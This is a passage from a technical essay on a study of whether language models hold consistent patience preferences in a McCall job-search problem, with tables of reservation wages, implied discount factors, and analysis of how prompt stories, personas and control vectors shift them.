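In theory, asking about each offer in isolation loses no information. A worker who refuses today's offer faces the same problem tomorrow, so the reservation wage stays the same however long the search lasts. Border shows that the best rule doesn't change even if workers can go back to offers they turned down. Isolated questions are therefore a reasonable way to find the policy a model would follow if it were consistent.

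People who go through a search don't behave so consistently. Brown and Flinn report a laboratory experiment in which subjects searched in real time. The reservation wage that would have earned them the most was constant, but the reservation wages they used fell sharply as the search went on. The evidence suggested that they increasingly minded the time spent searching, not that they were reacting to the money they had already spent. The Federal Reserve experiment could not detect a similar drift in language models, because each question started afresh.

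### Testing the answers for consistency

In each experiment, Cook and colleagues fixed the story, the benefit, the wage distribution and the chance of ending, then asked the language model about a range of offers. Before estimating its patience, they checked whether its answers fitted McCall's model.

Accepting an offer below b is always a mistake, because a worker can collect b every day by refusing every offer. Nearly every model sometimes made this mistake, although the larger ones generally made it less often. But a model can also avoid it by refusing almost everything. OLMo 2 rarely accepted an offer below b because it accepted too few offers in general, while Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted too many.

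A worker with a reservation wage refuses every offer below it and accepts every offer above it. The language models came close to this pattern in many experiments, but they sometimes refused a high offer or accepted a low one. Economists call such slips "trembling hand" errors, as if the chooser knew the right answer and pressed the wrong button. To allow for them, the researchers fitted a switching model with three numbers: a switch point, the probability of accepting an offer below it, and the probability of accepting one above it. They compared this with a simpler description in which the language model accepts every offer with the same probability, whatever the wage. An experiment had a reservation wage if it met three criteria:

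1. The switching model describes the answers better than a single probability does, according to the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.
2. The language model accepts offers more often above the switch point than below it.
3. It makes the wrong choice less than half the time on each side of the switch point.

If a language model sees 20 offers, refuses the ten lowest and accepts the ten highest, the switching model fits its answers perfectly. A language model that accepted each offer with probability one half would produce this exact pattern about once in a million tries. One that accepted 60% of low offers and 95% of high ones would meet the second criterion but not the third. Cook and colleagues admit they added the third largely as a matter of taste. It is still fairly lenient, because a language model can err on 40% of the offers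 on each side of the switching point and pass.

Finally, they checked whether any discount factor could explain the reservation wage. Often none could, usually because the reservation wage was below b. The table shows how many experiments passed each stage. These counts are the sample sizes in the published regressions, which appear to count experiments.

| Model | Parameters | Experiments with a reservation wage | Those that a discount factor can explain |
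|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 1,080 | 874 (81%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 billion | 1,030 | 736 (71%) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 billion | 1,044 | 626 (60%) |
| Phi 4 | 14 billion | 1,029 | 700 (68%) |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 14 billion | 758 | 324 (43%) |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 14 billion | 618 | 273 (44%) |
| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 226 | 186 (82%) |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7 billion | 134 | No estimates reported |

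Gemma 3 had a reservation wage in nearly all its experiments, so the total number of experiments for each model was probably close to 1,080. If so, the two Mistral Small models and Phi 4 also had one in at least 90% of theirs. OLMo 2 had one in only about a fifth, and that share varied greatly between stories. Mistral v0.3 accepted almost any offer, and Cook and colleagues conclude that it showed essentially no behaviour that McCall's model could explain.

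They summarise the pattern as larger models doing better, but size can't be the whole explanation. Phi 4 is barely larger than OLMo 2 but had a reservation wage more than four times as often. The two reasoning versions of Phi 4 are the same size as the original and did considerably worse, with Reasoning Plus making many trembling-hand errors. Their worse results are surprising because Microsoft specialised them for mathematics and logic, and the job-search problem has an answer a model can calculate.

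These tests are stricter than those in the dictator game, where inequality aversion could explain almost any set of offers. The job-search results would therefore look less consistent even if the models were equally coherent in both tasks.

### How the reservation wages responded to the scenario

A model could have a clear reservation wage but set it badly. Border works out that the reservation wage should rise when the benefit rises, when typical wages rise, or when wages become more spread out, and should fall when the chance of losing future income rises. More spread helps the searcher, who can take the unusually good offers and ignore the bad ones.

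The language models responded correctly to the average wage offer. When it rose by one standard deviation of the values used in the experiments, their reservation wages rose by $24 to $48. Most models' reservation wages were also higher when the benefit was higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in the benefit raised the reservation wage by about $26 for Gemma 3 and about $11 for Phi 4.

The models responded much less to the features that make the problem hard. More spread in the offers raised Gemma 3's reservation wage by about $5 and OLMo 2's by about $4. It changed the reservation wage by at most about $1 in the two Mistral Small models and all three versions of Phi 4, and it moved Mistral v0.3's strongly in the wrong direction. A one-standard-deviation increase in the chance of the problem ending changed the reservation wage by less than $2 in every model except OLMo 2, which was statistically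 indistinguishable from zero. OLMo 2 raised its reservation wage by about $6, although it should have lowered it.

In the example with a $150 benefit, a worker who cares only about total lifetime income should refuse offers below about $250 if the daily chance of death is 4%, but should accept offers as low as about $225 if it is 12%. An impatient worker would react less, and so would any worker if the experiments varied the risk only slightly. Still, none of the eight models accepted lower offers when the risk was higher, which suggests that they gave little weight to the chance of dying.

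### The implied discount factors

Cook and colleagues expected language models to be impatient. Developers train them to satisfy users, who usually want an immediate answer with few follow-up questions, and this training might make the models tend to act quickly in general.

The estimates fit that expectation. For most models and stories, the average discount factor was between about 0.2 and 0.8, well below traditional estimates for people. If each period is a day, as in the baseline prompt, a factor of 0.8 makes $100 in ten days worth about $11 now. *Individual Discount Rates*, a meta-analysis of human experiments, estimates an average annual discount rate of 0.33 after correcting for publication bias, equivalent to a daily factor of about 0.999. The gap is large enough to cast doubt on whether the estimates measure patience alone, especially since the models were instructed to maximise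 their lifetime income in the job search and to make as much money as possible in the asset game.

The estimates also varied a great deal within each model. For nearly every model, the standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.3 even when the story stayed the same. A factor of 0.5 in one scenario could easily be 0.3 or 0.7 in another that differed only in its numbers.

Some of this variation was related to the unemployment benefit, which shouldn't affect patience if patience is a stable trait. Phi 4's implied discount factor fell by 0.21 when the benefit rose by one standard deviation, and rose by 0.19 when the average wage rose by one standard deviation. The estimates for Mistral Small 3.2 and both reasoning versions of Phi 4 moved in the same directions. Gemma 3's estimate didn't change reliably with small differences in the benefit or average wage, but it was 0.26 lower in scenarios where the benefit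 exceeded the average wage.

In job search, changing the amounts of money changed the preference that the researchers inferred. This differs more clearly from the dictator game than the low averages do. In the dictator game, the models gave away about the same share whatever the size of the pot, which was the main evidence that their preferences were consistent.

It is less clear that the choices became more random, because Cook and colleagues did not estimate λ, the random utility model's noise parameter, in the job-search problem. Trembling-hand errors are a sign of choice noise, but differences between scenarios may not be. A model that answered each question the same way every time could still produce very different discount factors if it used a simple rule that ignored part of the problem.

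### How the story changed the answers

The choice of story had large effects. The table shows the implied discount factor, calculated from the published regression coefficients, for a typical scenario in which the benefit is no higher than the average wage. OLMo 2 has no separate estimate for the market game.

| Model | Job search | Market game | Asset game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
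| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Phi 4 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.44 | – | 0.96 |

Changing the asset game into a job search raised the estimate for Mistral Small 3.1 by 0.46 and lowered it for Phi 4 by 0.38. Four of the seven models appeared more patient in the job search, two appeared less patient, and Phi 4 Reasoning Plus didn't change.

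Cook and colleagues suggest that these shifts might reflect the models' knowledge of McCall's work. On this reading, most models are naturally impatient but act more patiently when they recognise the textbook problem. Phi 4 and OLMo 2 would be exceptions, naturally more patient but less so when they recognise the problem.

Recognition doesn't easily explain the exceptions. The textbook solution is the same for everyone, and for a worker who wants to maximise lifetime income it usually means holding out for a good wage, so remembering it should not make a model accept a lower one. Recognition also doesn't easily explain the differences between the market game and the asset game, since both disguise the original problem. The estimates for Phi 4 and Mistral Small 3.2 were both more than twice as high in the asset game as in the market game. The stories themselves probably matter, because a seller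 waiting for a better price, an investor holding an asset that pays dividends, and a worker without a job may suggest different ideas about how long it is sensible to wait. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that other interpretations are possible.

The exact sizes of the shifts should also be treated with caution, because the calculation leaves out every experiment that no discount factor can explain. These exclusions can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In Mistral Small 3.2, the average reservation wage was about $11 higher with the market game than with the asset game, which would normally indicate more patience, but the average discount factor was 0.18 lower. The wage comparison covers 1,044 experiments, while the discount factor comparison covers only 626.

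So the wording of the prompt can change behaviour in job search at least as much as it does in some of the one-shot games, but the researchers didn't control the direction of the change. They wrote these masks to hide the textbook problem, not to make models more or less patient, and the same mask moved different models in opposite directions. A mask written to encourage patience might work better, but the study didn't include one.

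### Steering with personas

Personas had little effect on the models' job-search results. Each model played 60 fictional Americans, and the choice of persona explained between 0.6% and 6.2% of the variation in its results. For Gemma 3 the figure was 1.3%, compared with about 65% in the dictator game.

This surprised Cook and colleagues, who had expected the descriptions to suggest different levels of patience and risk tolerance. They had given each persona a risk score based on its text, assuming that an entrepreneur would probably take more risks than a librarian. They now think the descriptions may not convey these traits strongly enough.

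Gemma 3's results make this explanation plausible, since the model can clearly act on a biography. But someone's occupation and home town give only a vague idea of the lowest wage they would accept, and the baseline prompt also tells the model to maximise lifetime income. An instruction such as "you are very patient" would be a fairer test of whether a prompt can steer this choice, just as "generous" and "selfish" worked better than biographies in the one-shot games.

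### Steering with control vectors

Cook and colleagues found it less obvious which concept to target in job search than in the dictator game. A worker who refuses an offer has to wait for a better one and risks dying before it comes. A language model might treat the decision as a matter of patience or of risk, so they built a control vector for each.

The patience vector and the risk vector could both change the models' answers, but neither did so reliably. Some models were very sensitive to them and others were resistant. The two vectors were about equally effective, so it was unclear from the results which concept the models were using.

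The published examples use the risk vector in the baseline job-search story. In Phi 4, changing the steering strength moved the implied discount factor across a wide range, up to about 0.85. This is a large effect, because unsteered Phi 4 was among the least patient models in this story, with a typical factor of about 0.2. The highest value was still lower than the researchers would expect from people. Gemma 3, whose unsteered estimate was already much closer to a human level, didn't respond at any strength they tried.

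Phi 4's result shows that steering can work well in a problem with many periods, but it doesn't show that the vector made the model more patient in the ordinary sense. The calculation assumes a risk-neutral worker, so it attributes any change in the reservation wage to the discount factor. Border notes that more risk-averse workers accept lower wages. If the vector made Phi 4 more willing to gamble on a better offer, its estimated patience would rise even if it cared no more about the future.

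Gemma 3 also needed extreme steering strengths in the dictator game, where Phi 4 responded readily, so its resistance is not specific to job search. The evidence that job search is harder to steer comes mainly from the finding that several models resisted steering in that task. Cook and colleagues do not report a success rate for each model, which would allow a direct comparison.

They offer two possible reasons for the inconsistent results. The problem may be so complex that it is hard to write pairs of prompts that isolate the right concept, which could limit how useful control vectors are in general. Alternatively, a model may spread some preferences across its activations in a way that a single vector can't capture well. Patience would then be harder to steer than fairness even in a simple task. They were still refining the method when they published, and they doubt that any one set of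 prompts will produce good vectors for every model.

They conclude more broadly that as a task becomes more complex, a model's preferences become less coherent and harder to manipulate. The larger models only partly fit this conclusion. These models usually followed a clear reservation wage, and a discount factor could explain most of those wages, though the factor varied between scenarios. The earlier version of the paper, by Cook (2025), made a weaker claim, that the answers suggested inconsistent preferences "in some cases". More coherent preferences were also not necessarily easier to steer. Gemma 3 followed a reservation wage more reliably than any other model, but the control vector could not move it.

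## The explanation that multi-period problems are too hard

Cook and colleagues lean towards blaming the complexity of the job-search problem for their weaker results there. This is plausible because a choice reveals a preference only if the chooser can work out roughly what the options are worth. In the dictator game, that takes little more than a subtraction. In the job search, a model has to do four things:

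1. Read five numbers from the prompt: the benefit, the average wage, the spread of wages, the chance of dying and today's offer.
2. Estimate what waiting is worth.
3. Compare that with the offer.
4. Turn the comparison into a yes or a no.

A mistake at any step can change the answer, and someone who sees only the answers may attribute the change to patience or noise.

### How a miscalculation can look like impatience

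The hard part is estimating the value of waiting today, because it depends on which offers the worker would accept later, and that depends on the value of waiting then. The usual method is to guess the reservation wage w̄, put it into the right-hand side of w̄ = (1 − β)b + β·E[max(w, w̄)], and repeat with each result until it stops changing.

In the earlier example, the worker's benefit is $150 and wages average $200 with a standard deviation of $50. If a 12% daily chance of death is the only reason to discount the future, β is 0.88. With a starting guess of $150, the first three rounds give about $198, $211 and $217, and later rounds settle at about $224.

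A model that stopped after the first round would in effect assume that tomorrow's offer will be the last. It would accept $198, and a researcher would infer a discount factor of 0.69 instead of 0.88. Stopping after three rounds would give 0.84. If the model worked through one round in some scenarios and three in others, the inferred discount factor would vary between 0.69 and 0.84 even though the model's patience stayed the same.

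A model could also skip the calculation and accept any offer that is at least the average wage. This rule involves no randomness and no view about the future. With the same spread of wages, it produces these discount factors:

| Benefit | Average wage, and lowest wage accepted | Implied β |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $200 | 0.83 |
| $150 | $200 | 0.71 |
| $180 | $200 | 0.50 |
| $150 | $180 | 0.60 |
| $150 | $220 | 0.78 |

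Under this rule, the implied patience increases with the average wage and decreases with the benefit, as it did for Phi 4. The rule also ignores the spread of offers and the chance of dying, which had almost no effect on Phi 4's choices. Phi 4 can't have used exactly this rule, because its reservation wages rose somewhat with the benefit. But a similar shortcut would explain much of the apparent instability without changing preferences or noisy choices.

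### How models handle other sequential and strategic problems

Hard calculations can bias models' answers in one direction. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, a 2025 paper, repeated an experiment in which a seller sets a reserve price, the lowest price they will accept at an auction. The best price depends on the chances that the item goes unsold, sells at exactly the reserve price or sells for more, and the models had to work these out themselves. In one version, the best price for a risk-neutral seller was 42, but the models' average prices ranged from about 18 to 27. Random mistakes alone would be unlikely to put every average so far below the optimum. However, a seller who dislikes the risk of not selling would also set a low price, so we can't tell from the choices alone whether the models miscalculated or were cautious.

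People struggle with unfamiliar stopping problems too. In *Digital Nudge Effects in Optimal Stopping Games* (2026), participants went through up to ten boxes containing different amounts of money and chose when to stop. Only 3.3% stopped in the range that is optimal in theory. But Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues (2019) found that people who searched repeatedly from the same distribution learned to stop nearly optimally, using thresholds much like a reservation wage. Poor stopping can therefore come from inexperience, and the language models in the job search had no such practice.

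The best evidence that difficulty increases choice noise comes from bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs. Each choice earns a reward and provides information about the chosen option. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the team behind the altruism vector) gave models and people two versions. The easier one had two options with fixed averages and lasted ten rounds. The harder one had four options whose averages drifted over 300 rounds.

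To separate random choices from deliberate exploration, the researchers fitted a softmax choice model with extra terms for trying uncertain options and for repeating the previous choice. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 all chose more randomly than people in both versions. Asking them to think aloud in the easier version made them less random and more willing to try uncertain options. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, set to think at length, chose less randomly than people. In the harder version, more thinking again reduced randomness in o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but neither explored uncertain options as effectively as people.

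These results fit the difficulty explanation well, since the models fell further short of people in the harder task and extra computation partly closed the gap. But the two versions of the task differ in number of options, length and drift, so the results don't show which feature caused the larger shortfall. The harder version also required the models to use a long history of their own choices, which the job-search questions did not.

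Other results are more favourable to the models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, showed that even a small model can solve a search problem with discounting. They gave Qwen3-8B a puzzle with three boxes, one of which contained a prize worth 1. The model could guess, or it could first check a box, which multiplied its eventual reward by a discount factor. The best policy is to guess when the probability of the most likely box exceeds the discount factor, and otherwise to check that box. If that probability is 60%, the model should guess immediately when the discount factor is 0.5 but check first when it is 0.9.

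Over 100 puzzles, Qwen3-8B followed the best policy 94% of the time when the prompt stated the probabilities and the model's reasoning was switched on. With the same probabilities but reasoning switched off, it did so only 20% of the time, so the model could solve the problem, but only by working through it. With reasoning on but no probabilities in the prompt, it followed the best policy 23% of the time, which is weak evidence about its ability because the best policy depends on the probabilities.

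The baseline job-search prompt had no instruction to show working, so some of the ordinary models may have failed at a calculation they could have done, at least approximately, by writing it out.

### Longer reasoning and random errors

Writing out the calculation gives a model more opportunities to make a random mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting errors into bias, which is the same each time a model answers a question, and variance, which differs between attempts. For squared errors,

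error = bias² + variance

Suppose the correct reservation wage is $224. A model that always sets it at $199 has a squared bias of 625 and no variance. A model that sets it at $199 half the time and $249 the other half has no bias and a variance of 625. The total error is the same, but variance accounts for none of it in the first model and all of it in the second. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance error-incoherence.

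The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so they also compared long and short answers to the same question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer answers were much less consistent, which difficulty alone can't explain. Length may be a symptom of incoherence as well as a cause, since an attempt that goes wrong early might also run longer.

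Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy general-knowledge questions, variance made up a smaller share of their remaining error. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose with model size, although the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. Instructing models to use a larger reasoning budget made most of them slightly more consistent. So reasoning doesn't have to make choices more random, but answers that happen to run long are more likely to be erratic.

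The distinction between bias and variance could also help explain the job-search results. Under the baseline prompt, the model's goal is to maximise its lifetime income, so each question has a correct answer. A consistently low reservation wage would count as bias, while trembling-hand errors look more like variance. The differences in implied patience between scenarios could reflect either. To find out which, a researcher could ask each question many times and average the answers. Averaging should bring the estimated discount factors close together if random errors caused the differences, but would leave the differences in place if a shortcut caused them.

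### How steering can damage the calculation

A control vector may disrupt a model's computation instead of redirecting it, even if the model can solve the problem unsteered. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured a steered model's preference separately from its ability to complete the task. They took the probabilities of two valid answers, one expressing the target concept and the other its opposite, and used their ratio to measure preference and their sum to measure ability.

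Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time, answers "no" 20% of the time and gives nonsense the other 20% of the time. After steering, it answers "yes" 45% of the time and "no" 5% of the time. The odds of "yes" against "no" have risen from 3:1 to 9:1, but the chance of a valid answer has fallen from 80% to 50%. A researcher who counted only the "yes" answers would see a fall from 60% to 45% and might conclude that the steering had backfired.

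In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference at first changed roughly in proportion to the steering strength, then levelled off. Competence peaked near zero strength and declined as steering grew stronger in either direction. Xu and colleagues found much the same pattern when they changed a model's weights instead of its activations. They suggest that training teaches a model to handle activations within a certain region, and that a strong intervention moves them outside it.

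This could make steering less effective in job search than in allocation games, because a model with impaired reasoning may lose track of the value of waiting but can still name a plausible share in a dictator game. The evidence is indirect, though. Xu and colleagues' measure counts any valid answer, which would include a "yes" to a bad job offer, and their tasks involved personality and open-ended writing, with no multi-period calculation.

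In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik find that steering vectors can do a more specific kind of damage by drawing a model's attention away from the tokens that matter. Attention controls how much information a language model takes from each earlier token. The model compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one and gives more weight to closer matches. Steering can disturb this matching. Their method protects attention to a small set of important tokens and lets attention to the rest change. Across several benchmarks, it cut the performance loss by a factor of five to seven and kept more than 95% of the steering effect.

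The important tokens in a job-search prompt would include the benefit, the wage distribution and the chance of dying. If a patience vector weakened the model's attention to those numbers, the model might make erratic choices even if the vector had changed its patience as intended. Applying Luo and colleagues' method to the job search would test this. If steering became more reliable, the original vectors probably interfered with the calculation.

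This kind of damage would not explain every failure. In the published job-search example, the risk vector did not change Gemma 3's answers, but damage to the model's calculation should have changed them in some way.

Steering can also fail to carry over to a model trained to reason. Liu and Sreedhar's *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* compares Llama 3.1 8B with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model. They built vectors to make each model more or less likely to choose the tempting wrong answer to questions about cognitive biases. In Llama, changing the steering strength moved the share of tempting answers steadily between 31% and 69%, with no incoherent output. In R1-Distill, the share varied by only 5 percentage points and followed no steady pattern, even though they tried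 four layers.

The vector failed even though the distinction between biased and unbiased answers was still readable from R1-Distill's activations. One possible reason is that a long chain of reasoning gives the model time to correct an early push. But Liu and Sreedhar tested only a fixed vector at a standard scale, and they stress that a better-calibrated or changing intervention might work. The questions were also about biases, not patience. Still, the result suggests that reasoning training could make a model both better at the calculation and harder to steer.

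### Where the explanation fits the job-search results

If multi-period problems are too hard for the models, more capable models should have more stable preferences, and the larger models in the job search did generally behave more consistently. This explanation doesn't obviously account for Phi 4's two reasoning versions doing worse than the original. But thinking reduced randomness in the bandit problems and was essential to solving the box puzzle, which fits the explanation.

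One way to reconcile these results is that the reasoning versions may have produced long answers in which random mistakes built up, as in Hägele and colleagues' experiments. Their extra training may also have changed how they interpret the prompt or commit to an answer. The three Phi 4 models differ in training as well as in how much they reason, so the comparison is not fully controlled. Switching reasoning on and off within one model would isolate its effect.

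Gemma 3 is a bigger problem for this explanation because it was harder to steer than Phi 4. It should have been easier to steer if weak calculation were the main obstacle. The difficulty of the problems can explain erratic answers, but it doesn't explain which models resist steering.

The models are also small by current standards. Those in the job search had between 7 and 27 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 can solve far harder mathematical problems than this one, and many can write a few lines of code to find the reservation wage. The errors in the Federal Reserve study are therefore a poor guide to how well these newer models would do if they worked the problem out, although a model that has to answer immediately may still use a shortcut.

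If difficulty is the cause, a capable model should behave consistently in the basic job search and become unstable only in problems that are hard for it, perhaps a search in which wages, savings and health all change unpredictably. If a model can calculate the reservation wage correctly but its choices still vary from one scenario to the next, the variation needs another explanation.

It is less clear how preferences themselves will change. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that models' answers to preference-based questions become more human-like as the models become larger or more advanced. That makes human levels of patience more plausible in newer models, but it doesn't guarantee stable choices, since people can be inconsistent too.

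### Giving the model the value of waiting

The most direct test would be to do the hard calculation for the model. If difficulty is the main cause, the model's choices should then become more stable and easier to steer. The prompt would have to state the consequences of waiting and let the model weigh them. It couldn't give a single value of waiting, because that value depends on the discount factor, and choosing a discount factor would decide for the model how patient to be.

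One way to do this is to let the worker keep today's offer open, which by Border's result leaves the best reservation wage unchanged. For an offer of $225 in the example above, the prompt could say that waiting costs $75 today and adds an average of $9.90 to each day's income from tomorrow, for as long as the worker lives. With a 12% daily chance of death, the worker can expect about 7.3 more days after today, so the later gains add up to about $73. This is less than the $75 cost, so a worker who only wants the highest lifetime income should accept. One who also discounts the future for other reasons has even more reason to accept.

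Cook and colleagues did not run the full experiment, which would compare the original prompt with one that supplies the calculation, each with and without steering. If the difficulty explanation is right, supplying the calculation should lead models to accept fewer offers below the benefit, and their implied patience should depend less on the benefit and average wage. A patience vector should also change the choices of models it hadn't affected before. If it still had no effect on Gemma 3, the problem would probably be how the model represents patience, or the vector itself.

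The box puzzle comes close, but Ding and colleagues supplied missing probabilities rather than the value of continuing to search, and they did not steer the model. Extra information helped much less in a more realistic task, where Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to look something up before answering a factual question. Telling it how likely it was to know the answer raised its average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293. In another task, they trained the model to read data files with rewards that depended on the penalty for testing its assumptions. It still always tested before running its code, even when the penalty for testing was relatively high. A model can therefore keep to a habit even when it is given the relevant penalties.

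A model may also do the calculation correctly and then not act on it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 27B to play bandit problems using a standard algorithm that gives each option a score, with a bonus for options it has tried less often. The model had to calculate the scores and choose the option with the highest score. It calculated correctly which option was best 87% of the time. When it did, it chose that option only 21% of the time. In 58% of those cases, it chose the best-scoring option it had already tried.

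If this gap between calculating and acting also occurs in job search, giving the model the value of waiting would not be enough. But Schmied and colleagues also found that when they made the model try every option at the start, it performed almost as well as the algorithm. With that difficult part of the task removed, the model could handle much of the rest.

Developers who only want good decisions can move the calculation out of the model. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a system that solves a workflow's recurring decisions in advance and leaves the language model to handle situations the solution doesn't cover. In telecom customer support, this brought a small open model within one task of a frontier model's score with 93% fewer model calls. The result shows how much an external solver can help, but the experiment didn't test whether a model's preferences become steadier when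 it knows the value of waiting. Steering the language model would have little effect on decisions the solver makes, so a developer who wanted more patient choices would have to change the solver's discount factor.

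## The explanation that the measurement creates the instability

A model could follow the same simple rule in every job search and still appear patient in one scenario and impatient in the next. Cook and colleagues infer the discount factor from the model's answers, and each step of that inference can add variation. The procedure used for the dictator game is less sensitive to such variation. Part of the contrast between the two tasks may therefore come from how they were measured.

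### Two yardsticks of unequal strictness

Cook and colleagues acknowledge that Fehr and Schmidt's theory can rationalise essentially any behaviour in the dictator game, and that McCall's model can rationalise less. The difference comes partly from how they fit the two. In the dictator game, they fit the two inequality weights and λ to all of a model's offers at once. Every offer has some probability under the softmax rule, so no pattern of offers can contradict the theory, and odd offers only raise λ. In the job search, they fit a separate discount factor, constrained to lie between 0 and 1, to each experiment. This last step has no equivalent of λ, so an odd reservation wage produces an extreme discount factor or none at all.

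The checks for consistency differ too. In the dictator game, the main check was whether a model gave away the same share when the pot changed size. A bigger pot is the same problem in larger units, and a model that always gives half passes. In job search, the researchers varied the benefit and the wages separately, which changes the problem itself, and asked whether one discount factor could explain the answers. The equivalent of the dictator game check would have been to multiply the benefit, the wages and their spread by ten. A model that always accepts the average wage or better would pass that check, because its answers would imply the same discount factor each time.

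A comparable test in the dictator game would change the price of giving, for example by having the other player receive three dollars for every dollar the model gives up. Giving a quarter of the pot would then leave both players with the same amount, so a player who splits an ordinary pot evenly out of dislike for inequality should give exactly a quarter. A model that still gave half would end up with a third of what the other player gets, which no aversion to being behind could justify. Its estimated preferences would have changed even though it kept answering "half".

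It would also be possible to give the job search a noise parameter. Refusing an offer is worth w̄/(1 − β), so accepting a wage w is better by (w − w̄)/(1 − β), and the random utility model gives

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w − w̄)/((1 − β)λ)))

The offer that a model accepts half the time is w̄, and McCall's formula then gives β. The steepness of the curve gives (1 − β)λ, and hence λ. An occasional slip would count as noise, as it does in the dictator game, and researchers could test directly whether λ was larger relative to the stakes in job search. The formula also suggests that impatient choosers should make more slips for the same λ, because a dollar of wage matters less to someone who cares little about earning it in later periods.

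### How one rule produces many discount factors

A language model that accepts any offer at or above the average wage follows one fixed rule, yet its implied discount factor falls as the benefit rises, and falls steeply as the benefit nears the average wage. In calculations for an imaginary model, with the usual average of $200 and standard deviation of $50, β (including the chance of survival) is about 0.83 when the benefit is $100, 0.71 when it is $150, and 0.33 when it is $190. A worker with a $190 benefit gives up only $10 a day by refusing a $200 offer, so under McCall's model, accepting that offer implies caring very little about the future.

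A worker with constant patience would have a different reservation wage in each of the three scenarios. With β fixed at 0.88, it should be about $211, $224 and $238. A reservation wage that stays the same across the scenarios therefore implies that patience changes.

The benefit also determines how much a small change in behaviour matters:

| Benefit | β if the model accepts $180 or more | β if it accepts $200 or more | β if it accepts $220 or more |
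|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| $150 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| $190 | None | 0.33 | 0.72 |

Near a reservation wage of $200, each extra dollar adds about 0.005 to the discount factor when the benefit is $100, but about 0.028 when it is $190. An error of a few dollars in locating the switch point could therefore dominate the estimate in the $190 scenario, though it would hardly matter in the $100 one.

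Random error also affects the average discount factor. If a model with a $150 benefit accepts wages from $180 up half the time and from $220 up the other half, its mean reservation wage is $200, but its mean discount factor is 0.67 instead of 0.71, so errors that cancel out in dollars make it look slightly less patient. When the benefit is $190, the $180 result drops out of the sample because no discount factor can explain it, and the remaining estimate of 0.72 makes the model look much more patient than it is.

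The same distortion applies to steering. Suppose a control vector raises the reservation wage from $200 to $220 in every scenario. The discount factor would rise by 0.08 with the lowest benefit, 0.14 with the middle one and 0.39 with the highest. An experimenter who plotted only discount factors might conclude that the vector had inconsistent effects, even though it changed the model's behaviour by the same amount each time.

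### Whether the reservation wages look impatient

The published regressions allow a rough check on whether a low discount factor describes what a model is doing. Someone with a fixed discount factor should raise their reservation wage when either the benefit or the average wage rises by a dollar. If q is the chance that tomorrow's offer will be acceptable, the two responses are

- to the benefit: (1 − β) / (1 − β + βq)
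- to the average wage: βq / (1 − β + βq)

The responses to the benefit and to the average wage add up to one dollar. Impatient workers should respond mostly to the benefit, since it is what they lose today, and patient workers mostly to the wages they might earn later. In the scenario with a $150 benefit, a worker with β = 0.20 should respond by 84 cents to the benefit and 16 cents to the average wage. With β = 0.58, the responses should be 55 and 45 cents.

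Phi 4's typical discount factor was between 0.20 and 0.58, depending on the story, so its reservation wages should have followed the benefit more closely than the average wage. Instead, a one-standard-deviation rise in the average wage raised them by about $42, compared with $11 for the benefit. Phi 4 seems to have taken the average wage as its reference point and adjusted a little for the benefit. An impatient optimiser would behave this way only if average wages varied at least four times as much as benefits across the experiments.

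Gemma 3's reservation wages, by contrast, rose by about $30 with the average wage and $26 with the benefit. If the average wage and the benefit varied by similar amounts, these increases would be expected from a worker with a discount factor between 0.58 and 0.82, the same range as Gemma 3's own estimates. The check is only approximate, because the regressions pool three stories and include a separate term for benefits above the average wage. Still, it suggests that the discount factor summarises Gemma 3's behaviour reasonably well and Phi 4's poorly.

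Neither model's reservation wages responded to the chance of dying. This creates another problem for the measure, because a model that ignored the risk would seem more patient as the risk rose. For example, a model that accepts wages of $225 or more when the benefit is $150 has an overall discount factor of 0.88. To isolate pure impatience, an analyst would divide that by the chance of survival, which gives 0.92 if the daily chance of death is 4% and about 1 if it is 12%.

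A low estimate of β is doubtful evidence of impatience, because a model that follows the instruction to maximise its lifetime income should have a β equal to the worker's chance of surviving another day. An estimate of 0.5 would be correct only if the worker had an even chance of dying each day, so a low estimate may instead reflect a failed calculation. An experiment to measure the model's own patience would have to leave the objective unspecified.

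### Other ways of measuring patience

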